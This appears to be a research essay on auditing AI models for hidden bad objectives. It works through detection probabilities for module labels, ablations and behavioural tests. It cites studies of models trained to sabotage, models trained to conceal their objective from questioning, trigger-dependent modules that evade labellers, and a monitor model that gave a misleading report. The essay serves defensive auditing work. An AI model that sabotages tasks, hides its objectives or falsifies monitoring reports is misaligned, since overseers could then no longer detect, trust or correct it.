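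Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a version of Anthropic's audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide. After an automated agent had produced about 2,100 test conversations, a human auditor identified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's report and scores pointed to only one saboteur.

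The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it left those findings out when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. The human succeeded by reading the conversations with the highest scores. A summary of 1,000 module labels could leave out the important one in the same way.

### One bad module among a thousand

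Suppose a network has 1,000 modules, one of which contains a bad objective. A reader of the labels flags the bad module 90% of the time, and flags each harmless one 2% of the time. These rates are invented, but 2% may be optimistic when harmless modules can have labels about tests, secrets or rule-breaking. On average,

false flags = 999 × 0.02 ≈ 20

correct flags = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

chance that a flagged module is the bad one ≈ 0.9 / (0.9 + 20) ≈ 4%

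A network with no bad module would also get about 20 flags, so flags alone do not show that anything is wrong. For a flagged module to have even a 50% chance of being the bad one, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one harmless module in 1,100.

Narrowing 1,000 modules to about 21 is still useful because researchers can then run ablations on the flagged modules. For each one, they would use the label to predict how removing the module should change the model's choices if it contained a bad objective. Suppose this test confirms a bad module 90% of the time and wrongly confirms a harmless one 5% of the time. On average, 0.81 correct flags and one false flag would remain, so a module that passes both stages would have about a 45% chance of being the bad one. However, the overall chance of catching the bad module would fall from 90% to 81%.

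The calculation assumes that errors in labelling and ablation are unrelated. They would be related if the module were active only in response to a trigger. A labeller that never saw the trigger would describe the module as harmless, and an ablation without the trigger would appear to confirm this. Researchers would do better to choose ablation inputs separately from the labelling examples, and to include some that activate modules that are rarely active.

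Researchers could also use a stricter threshold. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 1,000 modules below 5%, each test could have a false-alarm rate of only 0.005%. With a threshold that strict, researchers would probably miss more bad modules.

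### Selecting models by their labels

Labels are better evidence if nobody has trained the model to produce reassuring ones. Suppose 10% of trained models have a bad objective. The labels look harmless for 10% of these bad models and for 80% of good ones. If a model's labels look harmless, then

chance that it is bad = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.4%

Passing the check lowers the chance that a model is bad from 10% to 1.4%. If developers then penalise suspicious labels and keep training, gradient descent can reduce the penalty by removing the bad objective. But it can also reduce it by spreading the objective over several modules, or by giving the module that contains it a harmless second job that dominates the module's examples. This can happen even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. If bad models come to look harmless 80% of the time, as good ones do, the chance that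 a passing model is bad goes back up to 10%. The labels then provide no evidence about whether a model is bad, even if most of them are accurate.

Throwing away a flagged model and training a new one from scratch is less harmful. If each run has a 10% chance of producing a bad model, the first one to pass has a 1.4% chance of being bad, however many failed before it. But repeated failures suggest that the 10% figure is too low. Three flagged models in a row would be about 37 times as likely if the training method always produced bad models as if it produced them 10% of the time. If it always did, developers who kept trying would pass a bad model after ten attempts on average, so the number of failed attempts is important evidence about whether the model that passes is bad.

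The closest experiment tested confessions rather than labels. In their replication of the auditing game, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model not to reveal its objective. The model still exploited the biases as often as before, but its confession rate under automated questioning fell to nearly zero. Two indirect techniques also stopped working, although the training had not targeted them. In the original game, one of these, having the model write the user's message, had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples. The other, having it continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, had done so in 11.4%.

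The autoencoder feature linked to the biases was still active after this training. So evidence survived in one case and disappeared in another, although training had not targeted it in either. The experiment did not include training against the feature itself, which would have been closer to training against labels.

A modularity loss that does not depend on the labels does not create this pressure. The measure C, for example, depends only on the weights and the boundaries between modules. If a door-seeking agent and a red-seeking one have the same C, they have the same modularity loss, and making either one's labels sound better would not reduce it. Training with such a loss might still spread a goal over several modules, but not because a reader was looking for one.

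Researchers can reintroduce the problem without changing the loss if they train 20 models with different values of λ and keep the one with the most reassuring labels, because they are then selecting on labels. They could avoid this by choosing λ according to how accurately the labeller describes modules with known functions, and by not reading the other modules' labels until they have chosen a model.

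The same distinction applies to monitoring during training. *Section 4b*, also from the summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes an automated system that checked training conversations for features associated with deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness. Monitoring alone does not train a model to suppress these features, but repeatedly adjusting the training until the system stopped flagging them would put some pressure on the model to do so.

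### Whether the labeller is trustworthy

The labeller is also a trained network, so it might have a bad objective and write false labels for the modules that matter most. It could also be unreliable without being deceptive. In the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, one of the two models without sabotage training gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor.

Adding more labellers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two labellers each miss 10% of bad modules, 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same modules. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about current audits, in which the evaluating models come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

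Researchers could test a labeller by mixing in modules whose functions they already know and checking its labels for those. A deceptive labeller might recognise the planted modules and label only those honestly, so they should look as much like the real ones as possible. Ablation and replacement tests are safer because they compare a label with what the module does, and the result does not depend on who wrote the label. But if a model chooses the inputs for these tests or judges the results, someone has to check that model too.

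### Labels beside behavioural tests

Labels can be useful even if they miss several kinds of bad objective. Suppose behavioural tests miss 40% of bad models and labels miss 70%. If the errors are independent, using both leaves 28% undetected. If labels catch only models that the behavioural tests also catch, 40% remain undetected. The value of labels therefore depends less on their overall accuracy than on whether they catch bad models that behavioural tests miss.

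AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, suggests that even a tool that performs poorly on average can do this. Agents with the Petri summaries did worse overall than agents with no extra tool, but they identified a model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, against 17 without the summaries. They were worse at identifying a model's strong concern for animal welfare, succeeding in 37 runs, against 60 without the summaries.

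Developers already combine the two kinds of evidence. In its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic used activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence each other. One of Anthropic's auditing agents used interpretability to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it in conversation. A module label could also suggest a hypothesis to test, and even a rough label would be useful if it led auditors to the right question.

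Labels can also waste auditors' time. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they did not have, and agents followed these false leads. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. As a precaution, one team could complete the behavioural tests before seeing any labels, while another uses the labels to design new tests.
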